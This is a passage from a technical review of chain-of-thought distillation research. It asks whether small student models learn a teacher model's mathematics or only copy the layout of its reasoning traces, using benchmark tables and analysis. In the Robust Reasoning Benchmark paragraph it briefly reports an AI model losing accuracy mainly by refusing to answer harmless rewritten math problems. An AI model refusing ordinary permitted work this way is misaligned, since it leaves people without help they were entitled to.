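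Mang and colleagues had their model give only a final answer and collected its 64 most likely candidates. These included the right answer for 83 percent of the problems with miracle steps and 63 percent of those with other faults. They think memorized answers are a likely cause, because most of the problems were too hard to solve at a glance and had too many possible answers for blind guessing. But 64 is a lot of candidates. For a problem whose answer is 809, the list also included 807, 808 and 810, so the model may have had only a rough estimate of the answer.

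## Long traces and small students

A student can learn the template of a trace even when it can't learn to produce the steps. This is most likely when the teacher's steps are too hard for the student or the training set is too small to teach them. Long traces make the steps harder to produce because the student has to keep track of more earlier results, including those from abandoned attempts.

### Ten students and two kinds of trace

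Li, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, trained ten instruction-tuned students on solutions to problems from the 7,500-problem MATH training set. QwQ-32B-Preview wrote the long traces, and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an ordinary model of the same size, wrote the short ones. The researchers kept only problems that both teachers had solved.

A second comparison varied the size of the teacher instead. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct wrote one set of ordinary solutions and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct wrote the other. The scores below are average percentages over MATH, GSM8K, OlympiadBench, the AMC and the AIME.

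| Student | Long traces | Short traces | 72B teacher | 3B teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 14.8 | 19.5 | 16.9 | 20.4 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 27.0 | 34.2 | 32.2 | 33.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 40.3 | 43.4 | 39.7 | 39.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.9 | 47.2 | 48.9 | 42.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 59.2 | 54.3 | 52.9 | 49.9 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 73.0 | 59.3 | 59.5 | 53.0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 15.8 | 19.5 | 16.5 | 18.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 32.5 | 33.1 | 32.8 | 31.2 |
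| Llama-3.1-8B | 35.2 | 31.5 | 25.6 | 25.1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 58.2 | 54.3 | 57.6 | 53.3 |

All five students with up to 3 billion weights scored higher after training on short traces, and all five larger students scored higher after training on long ones. The gap for Llama-3.2-3B is small enough to be due to chance, but others are large even on the tests with many questions. Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 52.3 percent on MATH after training on short traces and 41.6 percent after training on long ones.

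Some of the loss may have come from responses that never ended. Qwen2.5-3B wrote an average of 3,385 tokens per response after training on long traces, compared with 576 after training on short ones. In one example, it repeated the same thoughts without stopping. Training on one long trace for every four short ones cut the average to 1,249 tokens and raised its score to 45.9 percent, higher than training on either kind alone.

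To find which words training had changed most, Li and colleagues also checked how highly the untrained Qwen2.5-3B ranked each token in the trained model's text. The largest changes were mainly in words such as "wait", "But" and "Let". That fits superficial copying, but the measure is poorly suited to finding new mathematics. Training could change an answer by moving the right digit from second place to first, a shift of only one rank.

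A student's starting ability may matter more than its size. The mathematics version of Qwen2.5-1.5B had much less trouble with long traces than the general version, although both have the same number of weights. The researchers suspect that small general models know too little mathematics to follow the long traces.

The evidence about teacher size is weaker. Qwen2.5-0.5B scored 3.5 points lower with the large teacher, but 2.5 of those points came from five problems on the AMC. When the researchers repeated the comparison with pairs of Llama and Gemma teachers, students with up to 3 billion weights did slightly better with the large teacher in some cases and slightly worse in others. The larger students more clearly did better with the 72-billion-weight teacher, but the small teacher was weaker than most of those students. The small teacher was also the same model as the Qwen2.5-3B student,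 so that student trained on its own solutions.

None of these comparisons includes the students' scores before training. *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026) reports them for the six Qwen2.5 students, using the same evaluation prompt before and after training. In most configurations, distillation lowered the student's score. For many of these students, short traces may therefore have done less harm than long ones without doing any good. Qwen2.5's developers had already trained these instruction-tuned models heavily on mathematics, so the models had little to learn from a few thousand solutions written by another model.

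### How much detail a step needs

Long traces have smaller steps than short ones, and they also contain extra attempts and checks. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Key Factors for Distilling Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, varied only the amount of detail. They had GPT-4o write each solution at six levels, from terse to very detailed, and trained seven small students on these solutions.

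In their example, a town of 684 people grows by 25 percent. A terse solution calculates 684 × 1.25 = 855 in one step. A detailed one first calculates 684 × 0.25 = 171, then 684 + 171 = 855. Suppose a student gets the single step right with probability *p* and each of the two smaller steps with probability *q*. If errors are independent and both smaller steps must be right, splitting the step helps only when

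$$q^2 > p$$

Suppose a student model gets a step right with probability 0.90. Splitting that step into two smaller ones raises the chance of a right result to 0.94 if the model gets each one right with probability 0.97, but lowers it to 0.88 if that probability is 0.94. More detail therefore helps only while the smaller steps are much easier than the one they replace; otherwise, it mainly gives the model more chances to make a mistake.

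The GSM8K results roughly fit this pattern. The table gives accuracy in percent, with level 1 the least detailed.

| Student | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM 3B | 18.2 | 22.3 | 23.8 | 22.6 | 22.5 | 20.9 |
| Gemma 2B | 49.7 | 52.4 | 53.4 | 52.7 | 53.4 | 53.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 59.6 | 62.3 | 62.6 | 63.5 | 62.3 | 61.0 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that strong students benefit from finer detail and weak ones do best at intermediate levels. The results for BLOOM, an older and much weaker model, support the claim about weak students. The claim about strong students is doubtful, because Gemma's scores barely changed from level 3 onwards, and both Gemma and Llama did worst at the most detailed level on the harder MATH problems.

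The extra detail helped because of its content, not its length. Padding level 1 solutions with filler until they were about as long as level 5 solutions lowered Gemma's accuracy on GSM8K from 47.6 to 46.6 percent. With real level 5 solutions, its accuracy was 52.9 percent.

GPT-4o also rewrote the short solutions in other formats without changing the level of detail. One version broke the problem into subproblems, and another restated the question before answering. Neither changed any student's GSM8K score by more than about 3 points. A third version used symbolic notation and did more harm, lowering Gemma's score from 53.4 to 47.1.

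Differences between students were much larger. BLOOM 3B averaged 22 percent on GSM8K across the six levels, while Llama 3.2 1B averaged 39 percent with a third as many weights. On MATH, training on full solutions instead of answers alone lowered BLOOM 3B's score from 4.6 to 2.8 percent but raised Gemma's from 9.0 to 22.3 percent. BLOOM is a good example of a student for which the steps are too hard, since it trained on worked solutions to competition problems at every level of detail and still solved almost none.

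### Which teacher suits which student

Even among long traces, some suit a student much better than others. Yang, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?*, had eleven reasoning models write traces for the same 5,000 mathematics problems, then trained five base models on each set. They generated the traces and repeated the training three times for each of the 55 teacher-student pairs. This group is separate from those behind *Parrot Mind* and the ten-solution experiment.

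The table shows seven of the teachers and four of the students. Scores are averages over MATH-500, the 2023 AMC and the 2024 and 2025 AIME.

| Teacher | Teacher's own score | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 92.3 | 77.2 | 58.8 | 31.2 | 26.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 91.1 | 77.1 | 55.8 | 29.6 | 28.1 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.3 | 66.7 | 47.9 | 22.9 | 15.2 |
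| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 87.3 | 76.8 | 61.9 | 33.3 | 28.2 |
| QwQ-32B | 85.2 | 77.4 | 61.2 | 33.0 | 27.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 82.5 | 74.6 | 61.2 | 34.2 | 26.5 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus | 72.7 | 54.1 | 40.2 | 18.2 | 14.5 |

DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion weights and Qwen3-4B-Thinking has 4 billion, but the smaller teacher was better for the two small Qwen students and about as good for the other two. A poor fit was also the suggested reason a large Llama teacher lowered the student's scores in the ten-solution experiment.

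To predict the fit before training, Yang and colleagues propose a measure called the rank-surprisal ratio (RSR). The student reads a teacher's trace and assigns probabilities to each token, as in SFT. A token's surprisal is its contribution to the SFT loss. Its rank is its place in the student's list of candidates, with the most probable token first. For a trace of tokens *t*₁, *t*₂ and so on,

$$\text{RSR} = \frac{\sum_k \min(\text{rank}(t_k),\, 100)}{\sum_k -\log p(t_k)}$$

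A lower ratio means a better fit. The ratio is lower for traces that the student would probably not have written but whose tokens are still among its top candidates. In a hypothetical trace of 100 tokens, the student ranks 90 tokens first, with a probability of 0.99 each, and the other ten vary.

| The other ten tokens | Sum of ranks | Sum of surprisals | RSR |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice, probability 0.99 | 100 | 1.0 | 99.5 |
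| Third choice, probability 0.05 | 120 | 30.9 | 3.9 |
| 50th choice, probability 0.01 | 590 | 47.0 | 12.6 |

The second trace gets the best ratio because it is unfamiliar to the student but close enough to what the student already produces for it to learn from. The student can learn almost nothing from the first trace, and the third is full of words the student would almost never produce.

Across the eleven teachers, the ranking by RSR agreed well with the ranking by the students' final scores, with an average rank correlation of 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement. The correlation was 0.49 for average surprisal alone, 0.33 for the share of right answers in the traces and 0.23 for the teacher's own score. Surprisal alone predicts the ranking poorly because scores are lower when it is either too low or too high. For Qwen2.5-7B, traces from Magistral-Small had an average surprisal of 0.55 and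 led to a score of 47.6 percent, traces from Qwen3-8B had 0.65 and led to 52.0 percent, and traces from gpt-oss-20b had 1.36 and led to 42.7 percent.

The researchers then used the measure to choose one trace per problem from 33 candidates. Students trained on the traces with the lowest RSR scored 6 to 8 points higher than students trained on random choices. Their scores ranged from 0.5 points lower to 1.2 points higher than when each student was trained on its single best teacher. The measure is therefore mainly useful for finding a good teacher with little compute, which took only 200 traces from each candidate teacher.

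The correlation is based on only eleven teachers per student, and it depends on the cap on ranks. It fell from 0.86 to 0.70 when the cap was 50 instead of 100. RSR also doesn't check whether the steps are right. A plausible wrong digit in a teacher's trace that the student ranked third would improve the ratio as much as a correct digit in the same place.

The results for gpt-oss-120b conflict with the comparison by Li, Xi and colleagues, in which four base models did better with its traces than with DeepSeek's. Llama-3.1-8B scored 21 points higher with the gpt-oss traces in their comparison, but 13 points lower here. Li, Xi and colleagues used about 500,000 problems, a hundred times as many, which could explain the reversal. A student may need many examples to learn an unfamiliar style before it can benefit from the reasoning. If so, the best teacher for a student also depends on the amount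 of data.

### Copied length

A strong reasoning model usually writes more on harder problems. A student could copy the typical length of the teacher's traces without learning when a problem needs a long one. *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?* (Hu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this happened in DeepSeek's six distilled students. The first idiom in the title refers to someone who tries to copy how the people of Handan walk, fails, and forgets how they themselves used to walk.

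The researchers measured difficulty by how long people had taken to answer the same questions. These covered arithmetic, formal logic, relations between items and everyday judgments about causes. The correlation between log human response time and log trace length in tokens was 0.64 for DeepSeek-R1, 0.34 on average for the students, and 0.53 for six comparison models without reasoning distillation.

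The distribution of the students' trace lengths matched R1's fairly well, but the students often wrote their longest traces on different problems than R1 did. After adjusting for differences between tasks, the students' trace lengths correlated with R1's at 0.32, slightly below the comparison models' 0.39, though that difference could be chance.

Hu and colleagues also divided each model's average number of reasoning tokens by its accuracy to get the number of tokens per correct answer. The students used about 2.44 times as many as the comparison models. From this they derived a "Linear Inflation Law", under which distillation multiplies a model's usual reasoning length by a fixed factor, however hard the problem is.

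That law can't explain the fall in correlation. If a student wrote *c* times as many tokens as its comparison model on every problem, the logarithm of its length would be

$$\log(c\,L) = \log c + \log L$$

If the students had lengthened every trace by the same amount, their correlation would have stayed at 0.53, because adding a constant to every value doesn't change a correlation. It fell to 0.34, so the extra length must vary from problem to problem in a way that doesn't follow human difficulty. The factor of 2.44 describes only the models' averages.

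The researchers call the comparison models the students' "pre-distillation" baselines, but five of the six students were trained from different models, which *DeepSeek-R1* lists.

| Student | Trained from | Compared with | Accuracy, comparison model → student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct | 69.3 → 77.7 |
| Qwen 7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 81.3 → 89.2 |
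| Qwen 14B | Qwen2.5-14B | Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 92.2 → 94.6 |
| Qwen 32B | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 94.0 → 95.5 |
| Llama 8B | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 81.9 → 86.6 |
| Llama 70B | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | the same model | 95.3 → 96.4 |

Instruction-tuned models are a sensible choice for such a comparison, but the first five students didn't start from them and so never had the 0.53 correlation. The comparison shows that these students match human difficulty less well than instruction-tuned models of the same size, but not that distillation took this ability away.

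All six students were also more accurate than their comparison models, averaging 90.0 percent against 85.7. The largest gain was on syllogisms, from 83.9 to 96.4. Human response time is only a proxy for how much reasoning a model needs, since a problem that takes people a long time may be easy for a language model. All six students come from one developer and one teacher, so the result may not hold for other distilled models. The study is reasonable evidence that these students use tokens inefficiently, but it doesn't show that their reasoning is empty.

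### Copied backtracking

SFT can also remove a habit the student already had. *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (Aneesh, Ibarraran and colleagues, 2026) reports a clear case in chemistry. The student, Qwen3-8B, had to predict the main product of a reaction from the starting molecules. The teacher, Kimi K3, wrote 40,000 short traces under five fixed headings, such as "Mechanism" and "Reagent roles".

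The researchers counted phrases that suggest backtracking, such as "wait", "let me reconsider" and "alternatively".

| Source of the traces | Traces with any such phrase | Phrases per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B before training | 100 percent | 11.9 |
| Kimi K3's training traces | 10.6 percent | 0.23 |
| Student after SFT | 12.6 percent | 0.27 |
| Student after further training on its own answers | 14.6 percent | 0.33 |

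After SFT, the student's rate was almost the same as in its training data and about 44 times lower than before. Kimi K3 may not normally reason like this. It could see the correct product while it wrote, and the prompt asked for a concise trace, so it had little reason to change course. The student learned to write the same way for a task where it couldn't see the product.

Backtracking hadn't helped Qwen3-8B much on these chemistry questions. It answered 1.2 percent correctly before SFT and 31.0 percent after, even though it lost the habit of backtracking. When the researchers asked the trained student to consider alternatives, its rate of backtracking phrases rose from 0.27 to 0.66 per 1,000 tokens, but its accuracy hardly changed.

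The student was also bad at revising its answers. After it answered, the researchers told it that the answer was wrong, even when it was right. The student then changed 31.0 percent of its right answers to wrong ones and corrected 6.3 percent of its wrong ones, so its accuracy fell by about 4.4 points from 28.7 percent. Aneesh and colleagues suspect that the student never learned when to revise because its training traces rarely show a revision. They didn't test this by training a student on traces with more revisions. They also haven't checked the phrase counts against human labels.

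The same traces affected a stronger student very differently. Qwen3.8-27B rose from 26.3 to 79.0 percent, while Kimi K3 itself scored 57.4 without seeing the product. Part of the student's lead over Kimi K3 comes from the dataset, which often leaves out the chemical that drives the reaction. Kimi K3 then tends to predict that nothing happens, whereas the students have learned what usually happens. But the 8-billion-weight student never learned to predict reactions that form a new ring containing atoms other than carbon, while the larger one got 42.7 percent of those right after the same training. The traces therefore contained chemistry that the smaller student couldn't learn.

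### Newer small models

The dividing line that Li and colleagues found at about 3 billion weights probably applies only to the models of that time. In experiments by Yang and colleagues, with all eleven teachers, Qwen3-4B scored higher than the older Qwen2.5-7B, and Qwen2.5-3B scored higher than Llama-3.1-8B. All the traces were long, so a small model with better general training can learn more from long traces than a weaker model twice its size.

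A large enough training set may also overcome the problem. After training on long traces, Li and colleagues' Qwen2.5-1.5B solved none of the 30 problems on the 2024 AIME. DeepSeek's student of the same size scored 28.9 percent, but it learned from at least 80 times as many reasoning traces and started from the mathematics version of Qwen2.5-1.5B. Either difference could explain the higher score.

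Very small models still have trouble, however. *Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?* (2026) reviews recent work and reports, in line with older findings, that small students learn better from short solutions and that even a little long data can sharply lower their performance. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B on the output of a teacher that makes several model calls per problem. The student stayed below the teacher even with more traces, longer training or updates to more of its weights. Qwen3-4B passed the teacher, but it also knew more to begin with, so the result doesn't separate the effect of size from that of starting ability.

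Newer students can also copy long thinking without learning when to end it. *Solving Without Stopping* (2026) distilled Qwen3-8B into students with 4, 1.7 and 0.6 billion weights, using a form of on-policy training in which the teacher's probabilities guide the student. At every size, when a student gave an answer, it was right somewhat more often than before, but the students did not learn to stop. Li and colleagues saw the same fault in Qwen2.5-3B, although the Qwen3 students were trained partly on their own text.

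A stronger student isn't fully protected from superficial copying. In their medical audit, Jiang and colleagues repeated the test on 500 questions with other students. Llama-3.1-8B's steps got worse after distillation, much as Qwen3-8B's had, and those of Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B got worse by less. Mistral-7B, the weakest student, improved in both its answers and its steps, though this result is less certain because its traces were harder to divide into steps. Still, it makes sense that a student with poor reasoning would gain more from a teacher's steps, as long as it can follow them, while a capable student may replace its own sound reasoning with an imitation.

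## Tests that separate copied layout from learned mathematics

A score on familiar problems can't show whether a student learned its teacher's mathematics or only the layout of the traces. The base model may already have had the ability or may have memorized the test, and the student can reach a right answer through wrong steps. Scores also vary by chance. *Evaluation is All You Need* (2025) reports scores from 60 to 80 percent across repeated runs of DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student on the 2024 AIME.

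Similar scores can also hide differences between students. *Off-Trajectory Reasoning* (2025) trained small Qwen2.5 students, each on correct traces from one of three teachers, and they performed about equally well on MATH-500. But one teacher's students were worse at recovering from misleading steps, and that teacher had the same weakness.

A more useful test gives different results for a student that copies the template and a student that learned how the steps depend on each other. In the pencil problem, there are 24 boxes of 36 pencils, and 17 of the pencils are broken, which leaves 847.

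| Test | Student that only copies the template | Student that learned the dependencies |
|---|---|---|
| New numbers: 38 pencils per box | Right layout, but a wrong product or the old answer, 847 | 24 × 38 = 912, 912 − 17 = 895 |
| New method: 17 boxes are damaged, not 17 pencils | 864 − 17 = 847 | 24 − 17 = 7, 7 × 36 = 252 |
| Grading each step | Tidy steps that are often wrong | Steps that are mostly right and follow from earlier ones |
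| Comparing internals with the teacher's | Similar only where the wording repeats | Similar use of earlier results too |

These are extremes, and a real student can fall anywhere between them.

### New numbers in the same problem

*GSM-Symbolic* (2024) made the new-numbers test well known. It turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates and generated 50 versions of each, with new names and numbers. The 25 models tested generally did worse on the new versions, which the paper presents as a sign of limited logical reasoning.

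Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the test with 20 of those models. They found a significant change in only eight models after accounting for the fact that 50 versions of one question are not 50 independent questions. The new versions also contained larger numbers on average, which explained the change in four of the eight. A lower score on new numbers may therefore come from harder arithmetic rather than a memorized solution.

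A later test includes a distilled student and the model it came from. In *VAR-MATH*, Yao, Cheng and Tan (2025) replaced the constants in contest problems with variables and tested up to five versions of each. One problem is to find the area of the region where ||*x*| − 1| + ||*y*| − 1| ≤ 1, and the new versions replace each 1 with another number. The table gives scores on the 2023 AMC, in percent.

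| Model | Original problems | New versions, average | Problems with every version right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the starting model | 36.9 | 22.7 | 2.0 |
| Oat-Zero-7B, reinforcement learning only | 65.6 | 54.4 | 36.8 |
| Light-R1-7B-DS, distilled | 78.6 | 75.8 | 54.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528, a later version of the teacher | 100.0 | – | 96.4 |

Light-R1-7B-DS is DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter student with further reinforcement learning. That extra training probably matters little here, because *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) puts Light-R1 within 2 points of the original student on all six of its tests.

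On problems with new numbers, the distilled model lost less than 3 points on average, while its starting model lost 14. If distillation had taught only layout, both models should have lost about the same amount.

Yao and colleagues prefer the stricter measure in the last column, on which the student does much worse than the teacher. They suggest that models like this one have partly overfitted to particular numbers. But the strict measure requires several right answers per problem, while the original score requires only one. A model with a 90 percent chance on each of five versions would get all five right only 0.9⁵, or 59 percent, of the time, even if it had memorized nothing. The gap between student and teacher may therefore only mean that the student makes more mistakes of every kind. The student's fall from 40.8 to 23.8 percent on the 2024 AIME may have the same explanation.

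In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) changed the text of AIME problems but kept the numbers. They used 13 kinds of change, such as reversing the words or mixing in the letters of a second problem, and usually told the model how to undo them. The accuracy of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro fell by only 3 and 8 percent on average, while some open models lost about half their accuracy. DeepSeek's 70-billion-parameter student scored zero on some of the versions that scattered the letters.

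This is weak evidence of copied layout, because a student that can't put the letters back in order never reaches the mathematics. Language models read text in tokens, which makes such puzzles unusually hard for them. All the models did fairly well when the researchers only swapped words for others with stated meanings, so familiar wording seems to matter less than readable text. Claude 4.6 Opus lost 52 percent, mostly because it refused to answer.

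Copying can raise a model's score on some measures of robustness. *Catch Me If You Can* (2025) combines several measures into one score, including how many words a model's new trace shares with its original one. A student that wrote the same template every time would score well on word overlap. The combined score stayed at about 0.73 to 0.74 however the researchers reworded the problems, although the traces were much less consistent in meaning.

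### A small change that needs a different method

Changing only the numbers in a problem can't reveal that a student model applies a learned procedure without checking whether it fits. *MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tests for this. Twelve annotators with strong mathematical backgrounds took 279 of the hardest MATH problems and wrote two slightly edited versions of each. Both versions have a different answer from the original, but the original method still works on only one of them.

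In one problem, ten people sit at a round table and three are chosen at random to present. The chance that the three sit next to each other is 1/12. In the harder version, they present in a set order, and the second presenter must sit next to both the first and the third. The second presenter must then be in the middle of the three, which happens a third of the time, so the answer is 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes treated this as the original problem and answered 1/12.

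| Model | Original | Edited, same method | Edited, new method |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3 | 95.0 | 78.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 58.8 | 51.6 | 27.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 36.6 | 31.5 | 10.0 |
| MetaMath-13B | 21.2 | 7.5 | 5.7 |

The new methods are also harder, so the last column alone doesn't show copying. The wrong answers are more informative, because a model that copies should give the result of the old method. After reading 20 failures, Huang and colleagues estimate that this kind of memorization caused about 40 percent of o1-mini's errors and 25 percent of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's.

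MetaMath-13B, an older mathematics model, had probably memorized many solutions. On problems from the MATH training set, it scored 32.3 percent on the originals and 7.3 percent on versions edited to keep the same solution method. On problems from the test set, it scored 5.2 percent on the originals and 7.8 percent on the edited versions.

None of these models was a student distilled on long traces, but a 2026 competition included one. *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* (Ishraq, Nahid and colleagues, 2026) describes an entry to the AIMO Interpretability Challenge, in which entrants judge whether a model that solves a problem will still get it right when the problem is rewritten. An answer counts as fragile if any type of rewrite lowers accuracy by at least 25 points. Most rewrites leave the correct answer unchanged, but one type adds a premise that contradicts the rest, so the model should reply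 that the problem has no solution.

The competition's models included DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, a distilled student, and gpt-oss-120b, which is often used as a teacher. Whenever two models had labels for the same problem, the labels agreed. Fragility therefore seems to depend more on the problem than on whether a model is distilled, although the labels cover only 36 problems.

Ishraq and colleagues gave contradictory AMC problems to Skywork-OR1-Math-7B, whose developers also started from DeepSeek's 7-billion-weight student. In 274 attempts, the model never pointed out the contradiction, and in 44 percent it gave the answer to the original problem, as a model copying a template would. The researchers didn't run the teacher or the starting model on these problems, so the fault may not come from distillation.

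### Grading each step

If a student copied only the layout, its steps should be no more accurate after training than before. To test this fairly, researchers can grade the steps of the untrained student, the trained student and the teacher in the same way. Jiang and colleagues did this in their audit on GSM8K and found that the share of wrong steps rose after training. But their student could already solve most of those problems, so it had little mathematics left to learn. A weaker student on harder problems would be a better test.

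The grader also has to follow how each step depends on earlier ones, or it may approve a solution that only copies the layout. In *Beyond the Answer Key* (2026), Qwen3-14B located the error in only 14 percent of altered solutions, and special training raised that to 82 percent. Anyone who uses a model to grade a student's steps should therefore first test the grader on solutions with known errors.

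Finding errors could also test the student. A student that copied only the layout should do badly, because a wrong step can have the same layout as a right one. *Beyond the Answer Key* trained several models on a teacher's explanations of which steps were wrong. After this training, Phi-4-Reasoning scored above 93 percent on all three questions about altered solutions, but Qwen3-14B did worse than it did with another training method. The test needs kinds of errors that weren't in the training, since a model might otherwise learn to recognize the typical alterations.

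### Comparing student and teacher

Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Where Did This Sentence Come From?*, traced a student's sentences on new problems to either its teacher or its own earlier habits. They had distilled students answer AIME problems and graduate-level science questions, then measured how probable each sentence was for the teacher, the student before training and the student after it. For a sentence of *n* tokens with probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, they used the geometric mean:

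$$p(\text{sentence}) = \left(\prod_{k=1}^{n} p_k\right)^{1/n}$$

A teacher sentence is one that was much more probable under the teacher than under the untrained student. A boosted sentence had a similar probability under both, but training raised its probability under the student.

Together, these two types usually made up more than 70 percent of the text, so on new problems the students hadn't gone back to their old way of writing. Teacher sentences were most common near the start, where the student analyzes the question and plans. In the students with 7 and 8 billion parameters, correct answers contained more teacher sentences, and wrong answers contained more boosted ones.

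Liu and colleagues then chose training traces with many teacher sentences, which raised average scores by 1.7 to 2.5 points compared with choosing traces at random. This suggests that the teacher's sentences contain something useful. But the method doesn't identify what that is, because it can count both "Wait, let me reconsider" and a correct new inference as teacher sentences.

Matos, Silva and Gonçalo Oliveira (2025), in *Cognitive Flow*, compared the order in which models carry out different kinds of step. They had a model label each step, for instance as calculation or verification, and counted how often each kind followed another. For each kind of step, they measured how far a student's pattern was from DeepSeek-R1's:

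$$D = \sum_j p_j \ln \frac{p_j}{q_j}$$

Here *p*ⱼ is how often the teacher moves to step type *j* next, and *q*ⱼ is how often the student does. A value of zero means the patterns are identical. QwQ-32B, which is not one of DeepSeek's students, served as a control.

| Problems | DeepSeek's three students | QwQ-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Elementary | 1.36 to 1.83 | 0.27 |
| High school | 0.07 to 0.11 | 0.07 |
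| College | 0.29 to 0.78 | 0.26 |

On elementary problems, the students also spent about 20 percent fewer tokens on verification than the teacher. Matos and colleagues conclude that distillation copies a style that doesn't adapt well to easier problems. But QwQ matched the teacher about as well as the students did on high-school problems, and better on the other problems. A close match is therefore poor evidence that a student learned from its teacher. The measure also doesn't assess whether the steps are right. Less checking may be sensible on easy problems.

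Research on the models' internals is at an early stage. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) tested whether a student attends to the same sentences as its teacher. Both models read 128 of the teacher's traces, and the researchers ranked the sentences by how much attention each model gave them. On MATH problems, the correlation between the two rankings rose from 0.70 before distillation to 0.78 after it. The models shared about 2.5 of their top five sentences on average before distillation and 2.9 after. Most of the agreement therefore existed before distillation, and a student can attend to the same sentence as its teacher without using it correctly.

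Baek and Tegmark (2025), in *Towards Understanding Distilled Reasoning Models*, used a crosscoder, a tool that finds patterns of internal activity in two related models and which ones they share. Some of the patterns correspond to self-reflection and to checking calculations. Distilled models also had their own reasoning patterns, which the researchers could use to make a model think longer or more directly. Distillation therefore changes more than the final choice of words. But a pattern that is active during a check doesn't show that the check works. A stronger test would be to change an intermediate result inside the student and see whether the later steps change as they do in the teacher.

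### The case for real transfer

Student models' scores on new, difficult problems are the best evidence that they learn more than layout. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a student that had learned only the layout would almost never produce the correct one.

*Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* compares distillation with reinforcement learning alone, using the same 32-billion-weight Qwen2.5 base model. The distilled student trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces for 920 problems from the 1983 to 2023 editions of AIME, a high-school contest. About 15 percent of the traces were wrong, and the researchers kept them. The three models trained by reinforcement learning used between 8,000 and 57,000 problems.

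| Test | Base model | Best model with reinforcement learning alone | Distilled student | Distilled student, words banned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 AIME | 16.8 | 50.6 | 61.2 | 50.3 |
| 2025 AIME | 8.3 | 33.3 | 50.0 | 38.0 |
| HMMT, February 2025 | 1.9 | 20.9 | 34.6 | 26.4 |
| MATH-500 | 70.1 | 90.7 | 93.8 | 91.7 |

*Quantitative Analysis of Performance Drop in DeepSeek Model Quantization* (2025) gives the teacher's reported score on the 2024 AIME as 79.8 percent. A bad prompt is unlikely to explain the base model's low scores, because the researchers used the prompt setting that worked best for it. Memorization is unlikely to explain scores on the two 2025 contests, because they took place after Qwen2.5's release.

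For the last column, the researchers stopped the student from writing words such as "wait", "maybe", "alternatively" and "but". Its scores fell, most of all on hard problems, but stayed far above the base model's. If the student's gain had come only from those words, nearly all of it should have disappeared. The student sometimes switched to Chinese to say it was changing its approach, so it had learned to reconsider, not just to write particular English words.

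The researchers measured this flexibility by having GPT-4o count how often each model tried a different approach or questioned its own progress. On the 2024 AIME, the distilled student did each almost eight times per response, much more often than the models trained by reinforcement learning alone.

The OpenThoughts project found large gains with a much smaller student. Guha and colleagues removed training examples that closely resembled their test questions. They also set aside four tests until they had finished designing the dataset.

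| Held-out test | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | After distillation |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 AIME | 8.0 | 53.3 |
| HMMT, February 2025 | 2.0 | 42.7 |
| LiveCodeBench, programming problems from June 2024 to January 2025 | 16.3 | 51.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, multiple choice | 12.7 | 10.2 |

The starting model had already learned to follow instructions, so the gains can't come mainly from learning to answer questions. The student did not improve on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions from many fields. That makes sense if the training taught problem-solving methods but little specialist knowledge.

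### What a skeptic can answer

The distilled students write much longer responses than the base model. On the 2025 AIME, the student trained on 920 traces averaged 15,034 tokens per response, compared with 1,088 for the base model. The extra text may let the student use mathematics that the base model had already learned.

The base model's results over several attempts don't rule this out. With eight attempts at each 2025 AIME problem, it solved 27.9 percent at least once, well below the distilled student's 50.0 percent on a single attempt. But its eight attempts total only about 8,700 tokens, so the student still wrote more. A fairer comparison would give the base model the same number of tokens, although it would then need a way to pick the right answer from its attempts.

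The word ban has a similar weakness. It removed the usual wording for a change of direction, but the student found other ways to make one. GPT-4o still counted more than four changes of approach per response on the 2024 AIME. The experiment shows that the student learned more than a list of phrases, but it doesn't show that the student learned new mathematics.

Large gains over a very low starting score are also weak evidence. In *The Distillation Game* (2026), Llama-3.2-3B scored 0.8 percent on GSM8K before training, 3.4 percent after training on answers alone, and 52 to 55 percent after training on traces from models such as GPT-5.4 mini. The low scores without traces suggest that the student wasn't working the problems out in writing. On the harder MATH problems, it scored 11 percent after training on answers alone and 12 to 16 percent after training on traces.

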